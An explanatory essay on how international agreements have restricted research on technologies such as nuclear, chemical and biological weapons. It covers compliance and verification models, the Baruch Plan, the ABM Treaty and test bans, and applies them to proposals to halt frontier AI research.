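# When International Agreements Can Halt or Restrict Research on a Technology

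## What it means to restrict research by international agreement

An international research restriction is an arrangement by which states jointly forbid, limit or license the search for new knowledge or methods in a field. Most arms control and environmental law instead governs things, such as the missiles a state may deploy or the chemicals its factories may make. Rules on research itself are rarer, though governments have considered or adopted them for nuclear physics, biological weapons and human cloning. A ban has no built-in end, while a moratorium, or pause, ends on a set date, after a review or once a stated condition is met.

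Artificial intelligence has drawn new attention to the subject. Some researchers want states to halt work toward superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, until someone knows how to build it safely. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that such a halt would have to restrict research as well as the supply of computer chips, because better methods and data would otherwise keep AI advancing.

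### From the laboratory to use

A technology usually passes through several stages. In basic research, scientists study how something works without a product in mind. In development, engineers turn the finding into a design. Testing, production and use follow. The stages overlap, but a rule can apply to one without applying to the others.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to study, make and store them. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Germany went on to make thousands of tonnes of it but never used it in battle. Paul Scharre, in a chapter reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, attributes that restraint to fear of retaliation, and notes that Japan did use gas against China, which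 had none. The ban on use therefore held between powers that could retaliate, but research and production still led to a far deadlier weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also prohibited development, production and stockpiling.

AI also moves from research to use in stages. Researchers devise methods and try them on small models, a company trains a large model, testers probe it, and customers then run it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states would prohibit training above a set amount of computing and restrict research that increases general-purpose capabilities. People could still run existing systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. This is roughly the reverse of the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their development.

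The argument for intervening so early is that knowledge is hard to withdraw. After 1945 the United States tried to keep the bomb to itself through secrecy, but the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important secret, that such a bomb could work. The disadvantage of intervening early is that harmful and harmless uses often still depend on the same research.

### The forms a restriction can take

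A binding treaty is the most formal way to restrict research. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would do so directly. Its Article VIII covers work that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification, the methods each party uses to gain confidence that the others are complying. This includes designing more efficient AI chips, but not application-specific work in fields such as medicine. A technical body would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which governments would have to monitor and open to review, and prohibited research, which they would have to prevent.

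Restricting research means intervening at an earlier stage of a technology's development than the usual precedents do. The treaties that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines for comparison mostly limit weapons, warships or emissions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which is among the stricter ones, forbids development but does not name research. The American Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 went further, proposing that an international authority own the uranium mines and conduct atomic research itself, but the plan was never adopted. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from that period that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, though most of them still fail.

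States can also adopt a declaration with no legal force. The UN General Assembly did so in March 2005, after its members could not agree on a treaty against human cloning. The declaration called on governments to prohibit human cloning and passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and continued to permit cloning research for medicine.

How much legal force matters is debatable. Scharre argues that states have routinely violated binding treaties and have sometimes held back without any agreement, because they are restrained by the prospect of retaliation in kind. But his evidence comes largely from weapons used in war, where the victim of a breach knows about it at once. A breach in a laboratory can stay hidden for years, and rivals cannot retaliate until they discover it.

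Scientists sometimes halt research voluntarily. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The halt lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety guidelines. Such actions can also influence people outside science. AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* observes that policymakers and the public tend to defer to what they see as the official scientific view, especially when a technology is new. It gives the example of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), where opponents of experiments would have had a harder fight if official climate science had favoured the idea.

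A funding pause restricts research by withholding money for it. In October 2014 the United States government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. Such a pause affects only laboratories that depend on that funding, which is a serious limit in AI, where private companies do most of the development.

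Governments may instead agree on common rules and write them into their own laws. Nuclear exporters coordinate their licensing this way. The approach works only if every important supplier takes part, because a buyer refused by one country can turn to another with looser conditions.

Finally, victors can impose a ban on a defeated state. In April 1946 the Allied powers occupying Germany prohibited applied nuclear physics there, along with other fields of military value, and supervised much of the remaining research. After the Gulf War of 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme, including research facilities, and sent inspectors to dismantle it. These are among the most direct restrictions on research ever enforced, but they are poor models for an agreement between rival powers, because none of those powers has lost a war to the others.

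### What would count as success

States may abandon a technology permanently, or they may only delay it, which is all a moratorium is meant to do. Research may also continue in secret or in countries outside the agreement, but more slowly than it otherwise would have.

Whether past bans count as successes depends on whether the aim was to stop a technology or to delay it. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years, whether by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. He found about 40 and concluded that prohibitions are in effect postponements, and that they have grown shorter as technology has sped up. But a government that wants ten years to make something safe would count a ten-year postponement as a success. It is also doubtful that bans have grown shorter, because Kelly's chart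 includes only prohibitions that have ended. Any recent ban on the chart must therefore have been short, while bans still in force, which might prove long, are left out.

Slowing research can be valuable even if nobody abandons it. Scher informally estimates that if states made the relevant research a crime, total effort on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a year's advance would then take between 10 and 100 years. It probably would not be proportional, because AI systems are doing a growing share of the research and are much easier to copy and hide than people.

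### Where the conditions come from

Many of the arguments about whether states could restrict AI research predate today's systems. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collected them in a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. The proposals relevant here are to regulate AGI research or to relinquish it.

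*Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies* (Wilson 2013) proposed a detailed plan for a single treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, since none of them fit neatly within existing international law. A standing body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave reasonable grounds for concern. If it did, member states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it, and its proponents could be required to rebut the concern before continuing. The treaty would also create professional bodies, modelled on bar associations, to police scientists' conduct, and a procedure for removing dangerous details from publications. The plan depends on states accepting the experts' ruling even when that means losing a lead over a rival.

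Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, and Joel Pitt doubted in 2012 that governments would ever agree to restrict AGI research. Sotala and Yampolskiy report their argument that no clear line divides AGI from narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, and that attempts to draw one have failed. AGI also promises obvious economic benefits in many industries. Governments are therefore unlikely to regulate it over speculative, long-term risks. An "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI plain to everyone, might change their minds, but full AGI could then arrive before diplomats negotiated a treaty.

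This objection claims that AGI is hard to define, that it is profitable, and that its danger is doubtful, and one of these claims can fail while the others hold. The doubt about danger has already weakened. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that mainstream academic opinion did not regard AGI as a serious threat, but by 2026 Scher could write that many experts in the field worry about catastrophe, including human extinction. That change of opinion does not by itself make AGI easier to define or less profitable.

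The survey describes other difficulties that point to further conditions. A country could pursue AGI in secret more easily than nuclear weapons, which need a large infrastructure. Limits in one country might spur others to work faster. Developers who privately thought the danger overblown might follow only the letter of the law. More hopefully, one writer noted that advanced chips come from a few expensive factories, which makes them easy to regulate.

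Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation, though they admitted that they did not know which approach would work best. They judged relinquishment unviable because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that the world had given up for good. Advocates of relinquishment cited China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's of firearms in the 1600s, and Western decisions to give up the pesticide DDT and the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably lacks. They also reported James Hughes's argument that the ban on biological weapons is a bad precedent because no country gave up peaceful biotechnology.

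Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, is less pessimistic about this history. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay on Verfassungsblog, lists technologies that states delayed, dropped or never built, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. In an undated comment on the project, Maas said his working list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been because weapons that were never built get little attention.

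The list is a good source of hypotheses but a weak basis for estimating a success rate, because few of the cases resemble an agreement between states to stop research. The essay sorts its abandoned technologies into ten groups and lists treaties among the causes for two of them. One is the weather-control programme of the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before the convention against hostile environmental modification opened for signature.

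Several causes usually act at once, and nobody can rerun history without one of them to measure its effect. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study of protest against earlier technologies, therefore gives its results as ranges. Its author interprets one as meaning that protest raised the chance of the outcome by 5 to 15 percentage points. Some abandoned technologies were also of little use. A nuclear-powered bomber had few attractions once long-range missiles could do its job, so its cancellation reveals little about whether states can forgo something they badly want. Maas accepts that perceived unviability or cost explains some of his cases, but finds others in which concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have made a real difference. He also concedes that AI lacks several features that helped in the past, such as a long development period with no profit along the way,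 control by a single institution, and strong public aversion.

### What goes into AI research

Applying any of this to AI requires knowing what AI research uses, which is mainly compute, algorithms, data and talent. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Running the finished model is called inference. Compute is the processing capacity for both, and it comes from specialised chips that data centres hold by the thousand. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Algorithms are the methods for structuring the model and adjusting its numbers. Data are the examples, such as text, images and computer code. Talent means the people with the skill to improve the other three.

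One input to AI development can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a treaty capped every training run at a fixed number of FLOP, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of capability each year. After three years, a run at the cap would match one that needed eight times that much compute when the treaty began. This is why proposals such as *The Closing Window* pair a limit on compute with limits on research. Chips and data centres are also easier for outsiders to monitor than new methods, because the hardware is bulky and a method can be sent by email.

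The historical cases, the objections to regulating AI and the nature of its inputs suggest these conditions:

- whether each rival state does better under a joint halt than by racing on
- whether a rule can separate forbidden work from permitted work
- how many people are able to do the work
- how much money depends on its continuing
- how far governments, scientists and the public agree that it is dangerous
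- whether it needs scarce physical equipment that inspectors can find and count
- whether the parts that need little equipment leave any trace
- what a state gains by joining and loses by cheating
- how long the agreement can last as technology and politics change

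## The bargain between rival states

Two rival states may both pursue a dangerous technology even though each would prefer that neither did. A state that stops while its rival secretly continues falls behind, while one that continues after its rival stops can take the lead. Continuing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both continue, and each ends up worse off than if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement offers a way out only if each state expects the other to discover cheating and respond to it.

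### A simple model of compliance

A rough model of that expectation needs four quantities:

- C is what a state gains from mutual restraint, compared with an open race.
- B is what it gains from an undetected breakout, meaning a departure from the agreement to get ahead.
- P is what it loses if the other side detects the breakout and responds.
- p is the probability that the other side does so.

A state that cheats gains B with probability 1 − p and loses P with probability p. It does at least as well by complying when

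C ≥ (1 − p)B − pP

which rearranges to

p ≥ (B − C) / (B + P)

Suppose that C is 10, B is 50 and P is 30, in arbitrary units. Then p must be at least 40/80, or 0.5. At that level cheating is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 10 on average, exactly what the state gets by complying. Changing one value at a time gives these results:

| Change | C | B | P | Lowest p that secures compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
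| Starting values | 10 | 50 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Restraint is worth twice as much | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.38 |
| The penalty doubles | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0.36 |
| There is no penalty | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Breakout is worth twice as much | 10 | 100 | 30 | 0.69 |
| Breakout is worth twenty times as much | 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.96 |

If a technology might give one state lasting dominance, violations of an agreement restricting it would have to be nearly certain to be detected, unless the penalty rose with the potential gain. Inspections would be unnecessary if states gained as much by complying as by breaking the agreement.

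Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If the other side responded to only half of the violations it detected, and the cheater otherwise kept its gain, the chance of detection would have to rise from 0.5 to 1 with the starting values.

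The model is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these quantities. It treats each government as a single calculating actor and the two sides as equals. It leaves out false alarms, third countries, and whether detection comes too late to matter, although the time available for a response could shrink as AI improves. States also negotiate for reasons other than mutual benefit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought advantage over the Soviet Union as well as stability when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A government with that aim might reject a deal that helped both sides if it helped the rival more.

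### When inspection is itself a threat

States often refuse inspections that would make cheating easier to detect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation. Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to satisfy the monitoring state without compromising the security of the state being inspected.

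Their formal model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In slightly simplified notation, the arming state will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates beyond what the two sides would get without it, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because the weapon appears or because the monitoring state finds the programme first. The right side is the expected net gain from cheating.

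This adds speed to the simple inequality. Without discounting, and with S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, τ must be at least one third if each period of effort has a 10 percent chance of success, and at least seven eighths if the chance is 20 percent.

Deterring cheating requires a minimum level of monitoring, but the danger from inspection also sets a maximum. Above it, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Suppose that inspections must catch 60 percent of violations to deter cheating, but that any inspections catching more than 40 percent would expose the host to attack. Then no level of transparency works, even though both states would be better off with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when inspection reveals nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect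 monitoring, a breach would leave both sides where they would have been without a deal, so the monitoring state risks nothing by trying one.

After the Gulf War, Iraq faced a severe trade-off between proving that it had disarmed and protecting Saddam Hussein. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

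Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the yard. They failed to limit air forces. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, so only intrusive inspections would have worked, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower rules. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

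A government that plans to cheat will also say it needs secrecy, so official objections to inspection are weak evidence on their own. The Iraqi case is more convincing because Iraq had no weapons to hide, and captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger that inspectors posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in two centuries. This figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

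A trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, and better sensors could make inspectors unnecessary. Open societies would probably reach agreements more easily. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage to the Soviet Union, and a similar complaint could arise between the United States and China.

### Telling military from civilian uses

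Aircraft were harder to limit than battleships because civilian and military versions were so similar. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to measure how this similarity varies across all modern weapons. Nearly every technology is dual-use, meaning that harmful and legitimate uses draw on the same materials, skills or knowledge, so they divided dual use into two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on whether the two look different, develop along separate paths, and appear in different places, and on how fast a state could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs closer monitoring. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it tends to be higher when the technology is cheap. When integration is high, an inspector checking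 one item may learn about many others.

The dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Because some changed character over time, it counts 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe drew the technologies from existing lists and checked them against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They then wrote a case study of each technology, rated both properties as high or low, and recorded whether states had reached agreements and with what kind of monitoring.

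| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Agreements in both |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Negotiated agreements in 13, and terms imposed on defeated powers in 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Agreements in 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | An agreement in 1, without verification |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the bottom row a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and modern biotechnology, and the only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention. Nuclear technology is also hard to sort into civilian and military, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but the technology has few uses and is usually separate from other military activity. When West German officials considered nuclear inspections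 in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear industry and did not mention wider military risks.

A technology can also change categories when its military and civilian uses become harder to tell apart. In the late 1950s and 1960s, American intelligence could distinguish Soviet scientific satellites from orbiting weapons fairly confidently, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite systems. The Americans refused, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

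The pattern fits the theory well, but there are only five episodes in the dead zone, and the researchers who rated the technologies knew how each case had ended. Chemical and modern biological weapons received the same ratings, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration, but Vaynman and Volpe placed only the biological weapons in the dead zone. Chemical weapons have an agreement with intrusive inspections, so placing them there too would have produced a clear counterexample.

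The causes are sometimes debatable too. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, while the SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the difference. Vaynman and Volpe point instead to a change in the rockets. Military missiles had moved into hardened silos, while civilian launchers had grown larger and still used open pads. Both changes would have raised p.

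### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed an agreement that would have controlled both atomic research and atomic weapons. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, had argued in September 1944 for international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records their view that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most.

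The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed its international authority because it judged inspection alone certain to fail. If governments ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to judge each plant's purpose. Under the plan, only the authority could run such plants, so any national plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. In the model's terms, the plan raised p by removing the need to distinguish civilian from military work.

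President Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he chose the elder statesman Bernard Baruch to present the plan because he trusted him to defend American interests. Baruch added mandatory inspections and the threat of sanctions. On 14 June he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that violators must face "immediate and certain" punishment, and that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment.

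Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, states would first sign a convention prohibiting the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after it was in force. Gromyko also refused any change to the veto.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs in stages as international control took effect. Until then it would remain the only nuclear power, while the Soviet Union opened itself to inspectors and stopped its own bomb project. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. A compromise would have left both with part of the risk, and neither trusted the other enough to accept it.

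The commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, but the plan made no progress in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union opposed it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In January 1952 it proposed that prohibition and control begin simultaneously, which removed much of the dispute over which should come first, but it still insisted that the control body not interfere in domestic affairs. No agreement followed, so the order of steps was not the only obstacle, and access for inspectors remained a serious one.

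It is less clear whether better terms could have succeeded. Soviet records in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If Stalin wanted a bomb above all, his C was close to zero and his B was very large. Baruch's automatic punishment would have raised P, making members less likely to cheat, but it also made joining less attractive to a state that expected to be outvoted. The compliance inequality leaves out this second effect because it applies only to states that have already joined.

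### Conditions drawn from past weapons bans

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined attempts to control weapons from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They conclude that success depends on how desirable and how feasible control is. Control is more desirable when a weapon has less military value and seems more horrible, for example because it causes cruel injuries, harms civilians, or threatens stability or the political order. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply, whether they can verify that others comply, and how many states must take part.

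In 2015, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof identified eight factors that affect whether a ban on a weapon succeeds. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. It is less likely to succeed if the weapon has proved useful, or if nothing else can do the same job. A narrow, clear rule helps. So does an earlier treaty on the weapon, unless new technology has since made the weapon more valuable. Campaigns and public opinion can help, though Crootof considers them far from decisive. The last factor is how many states support the ban, and which ones.

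Both lists give the most weight to military value, which corresponds to B in the inequality, and both include clear rules and the participation of the right states. Scharre and Lamberth also include verification and the ability to comply, neither of which is among Crootof's eight factors. Crootof may have left them out partly because she studied bans on weapons, and the use of a forbidden weapon in battle is hard to hide. Nobody outside a laboratory sees a forbidden experiment, so verification matters more for research than her list suggests.

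The ability to comply is easy to overlook. In the early twentieth century, states agreed to limit submarine attacks and the bombing of cities. They showed restraint at first in wartime, but abandoned it when the rules proved impractical in combat. Similarly, a government might sign a halt on AI research in good faith and then find it could not control its own companies.

The number of states matters because every important participant has to keep the agreement. If each of two states has a 95 percent chance of complying, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both comply is about 90 percent. With ten such states, the chance that all comply is about 60 percent.

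### How AI compares

AI scores badly on most of these measures. A company can use the same model and chips to write software or to plan a military operation, and armed forces and businesses are adopting AI for a growing range of tasks. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI falls in the dead zone, because inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems, which could reveal military and commercial secrets. A breakout to superintelligence might also be worth far more than any earlier weapon, and progress might come too fast for rivals to respond. B would then be very large in the inequality, so p would have to be close to 1, but p is likely to be low for AI.

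One proposed alternative to a halt is to regulate how states use AI without restricting the capability itself. Proponents acknowledge that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but advocates of a halt fear irreversible harm.

The dead-zone verdict applies to military uses of AI, but a halt could also cover civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the wars could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. States could similarly prohibit every training run above a set size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to measure computing rather than judge intentions, and computing on that scale needs large buildings and specialised chips. Inspectors might not need to see the model if they had a device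 that revealed only the size of the run, as the missile sensor revealed only the type of missile.

A deal of this kind requires everyone to give up the technology's civilian value, which reduces C. Coe and Vaynman warn that the deal fails if that value is too high, but they leave the question outside their model. For AI, the value could be very large. Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but exclude them from the dataset because neither is itself a weapon or a weapon platform. They add that states have had little to gain from mutual restraint in such technologies, and so little reason to seek agreements. The lack of past agreements on chips is therefore poor evidence that such agreements are impossible.

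The amount of monitoring needed also depends on what governments expect from a breakout. Suppose a government values undetected success at 50 but sees a 20 percent chance that the project would instead end in a disaster, which it values at −200. The expected value of an undetected breakout is then 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 0, so if C is 10, the government would comply without any inspection. A government that put the chance of disaster at 5 percent would expect to gain 37.5 from an undetected breakout, and would comply only if p were at least 0.41. Two states could therefore accept the same evidence about AI's power and still need very different amounts of monitoring because they disagree about its danger.

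A cap on large training runs is the part of a halt most like the limits on battleships, since both apply to something big and slow to build. Research on better methods is much less visible. A small team can test a new idea on a modest number of chips, inside an organisation that also does permitted work. Inspectors would have to examine the code and experiments that companies and armed forces most want to keep secret.

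## The boundary between permitted and forbidden work

Most arms control treaties forbid a visible step that research leads to or depends on, such as a field trial or an explosion, rather than the research itself. A rival can detect that step without sending inspectors into laboratories. Negotiators also do not have to separate harmful knowledge from harmless knowledge, and each state can keep studying the technology in case the agreement collapses. The disadvantage is that scientists may lawfully carry the work up to the forbidden step.

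The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the protocol's wording would not keep anyone from testing such a laser. A few agreements restrict earlier stages of work, and their drafters had to decide exactly where the restriction began.

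### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each government feared that if one side built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the treaty allowed each side up to 100 interceptor missiles at each of two sites. But a limit on deployment alone would have let either side finish developing a nationwide system and then build it quickly.

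Article V therefore applied at an earlier stage. The parties agreed "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Fixed land-based systems were exempt. The Department of State (1972) told President Nixon that each side could continue developing and testing those at agreed ranges, with at most 15 launchers. The American ranges were in New Mexico and on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet range was in Kazakhstan.

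The treaty did not define "develop". In July 1972 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the prohibition began when a prototype or "breadboard model" (a rough working assembly of the parts) left the laboratory for field testing. He explained that satellites and other remote sensors could not monitor earlier work, and that the Soviet negotiators understood the word the same way. Both governments also wanted to continue their research on missile defence.

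Some testimony suggested a looser rule. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, a brief from a conservative think tank, mentions a reading that would let states develop a system up to the point of deployment. That reading is hard to accept because Article V prohibits development and testing as well as deployment.

A dispute over a different word nearly wrecked the treaty. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Many of the proposed weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, would have operated in space, where Article V seemed to prohibit testing them. *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986) recounts how the administration changed its position. On 4 October 1985 a group of senior officials adopted a "broad interpretation" that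 allowed such tests, and two days later the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced it on television. After an outcry, Reagan decided on 11 October that the broad interpretation was legally correct but that SDI would keep to the traditional one for the time being.

The legal argument was about what counted as an ABM system. Article II defined it as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Reagan's lawyers took these words to confine the treaty to the technologies of 1972. Their opponents thought the definition covered anything that did the same job, and the list only described the equipment in use at the time.

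Both sides also cited Agreed Statement D, which the two delegations had initialled on the day of the signing. It provided for talks on limits if systems based on "other physical principles" were "created in the future". Supporters of the broad interpretation argued that nobody could create such a system without developing and testing it, so the treaty must allow both. Their opponents answered that the statement referred to fixed systems on land, which the treaty already allowed states to develop and test.

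John Rhinelander, a legal adviser to the American negotiators, thought the broad interpretation absurd. In 1972 the Soviet Union was strong in existing interceptors and the United States in new technologies, so under that interpretation Moscow would have accepted a permanent ban on its own strength while leaving the Americans free to develop theirs. Irish found the text ambiguous but thought it favoured the traditional view, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race had to cover new technology. He added that a few extra words, such as "whether based on current or new physical principles", would have prevented the dispute. The Department of State also left the gap open in 1972, when it ruled out deploying future systems but did not mention testing them.

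In late 1987 Congress settled the matter in practice by refusing to pay for tests that went beyond the traditional interpretation. That interpretation still permitted a good deal of work. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* describes an SDI programme of conceptual designs, laboratory tests and planned field tests of new technologies at fixed sites on land.

Officials also looked for experiments that stopped just short of what was forbidden. Under one plan, called Zenith Star, a laser in orbit would have fired at accelerating rockets. The Defense Department argued in 1988 that this would not count as testing against missiles, partly because the rockets would be accelerating downward rather than upward. The test never took place. Brent Scowcroft, who soon afterwards became national security adviser, suggested asking instead whether the United States would object if it saw the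 Soviets doing the same thing.

Throughout the dispute, both governments agreed that laboratory research was legal. Smith's line between the laboratory and the field was fairly easy to apply. The list of technologies caused the trouble, because it described those that existed when the treaty was signed, and scientists later invented new ones.

### The nuclear test bans

The test bans set the boundary at a nuclear explosion. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and it took effect that October. By 1971, according to *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements* (1972), 105 states had ratified or joined it.

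The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Testing therefore moved underground. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, most of them after 1963, so the treaty reduced fallout far more than it slowed weapons research.

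The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere but does not define them. The United States interprets the treaty as forbidding any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Scientists may still do calculations, run simulations and carry out "subcritical" experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction.

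American weapons laboratories had already stopped nuclear explosive testing in September 1992, and they built a research programme around what remained legal. They bought some of the world's fastest supercomputers to simulate explosions and built powerful X-ray machines to photograph mock warheads as they imploded. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat and compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel to reproduce some of the conditions inside a weapon. The programme's main purpose is to keep old warheads reliable without nuclear explosive tests, but it also maintains the skills needed to design new ones.

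During negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, India objected that banning only explosions would favour countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Those countries could check their simulations against decades of test results, while a newcomer would have none. India refused to sign the treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

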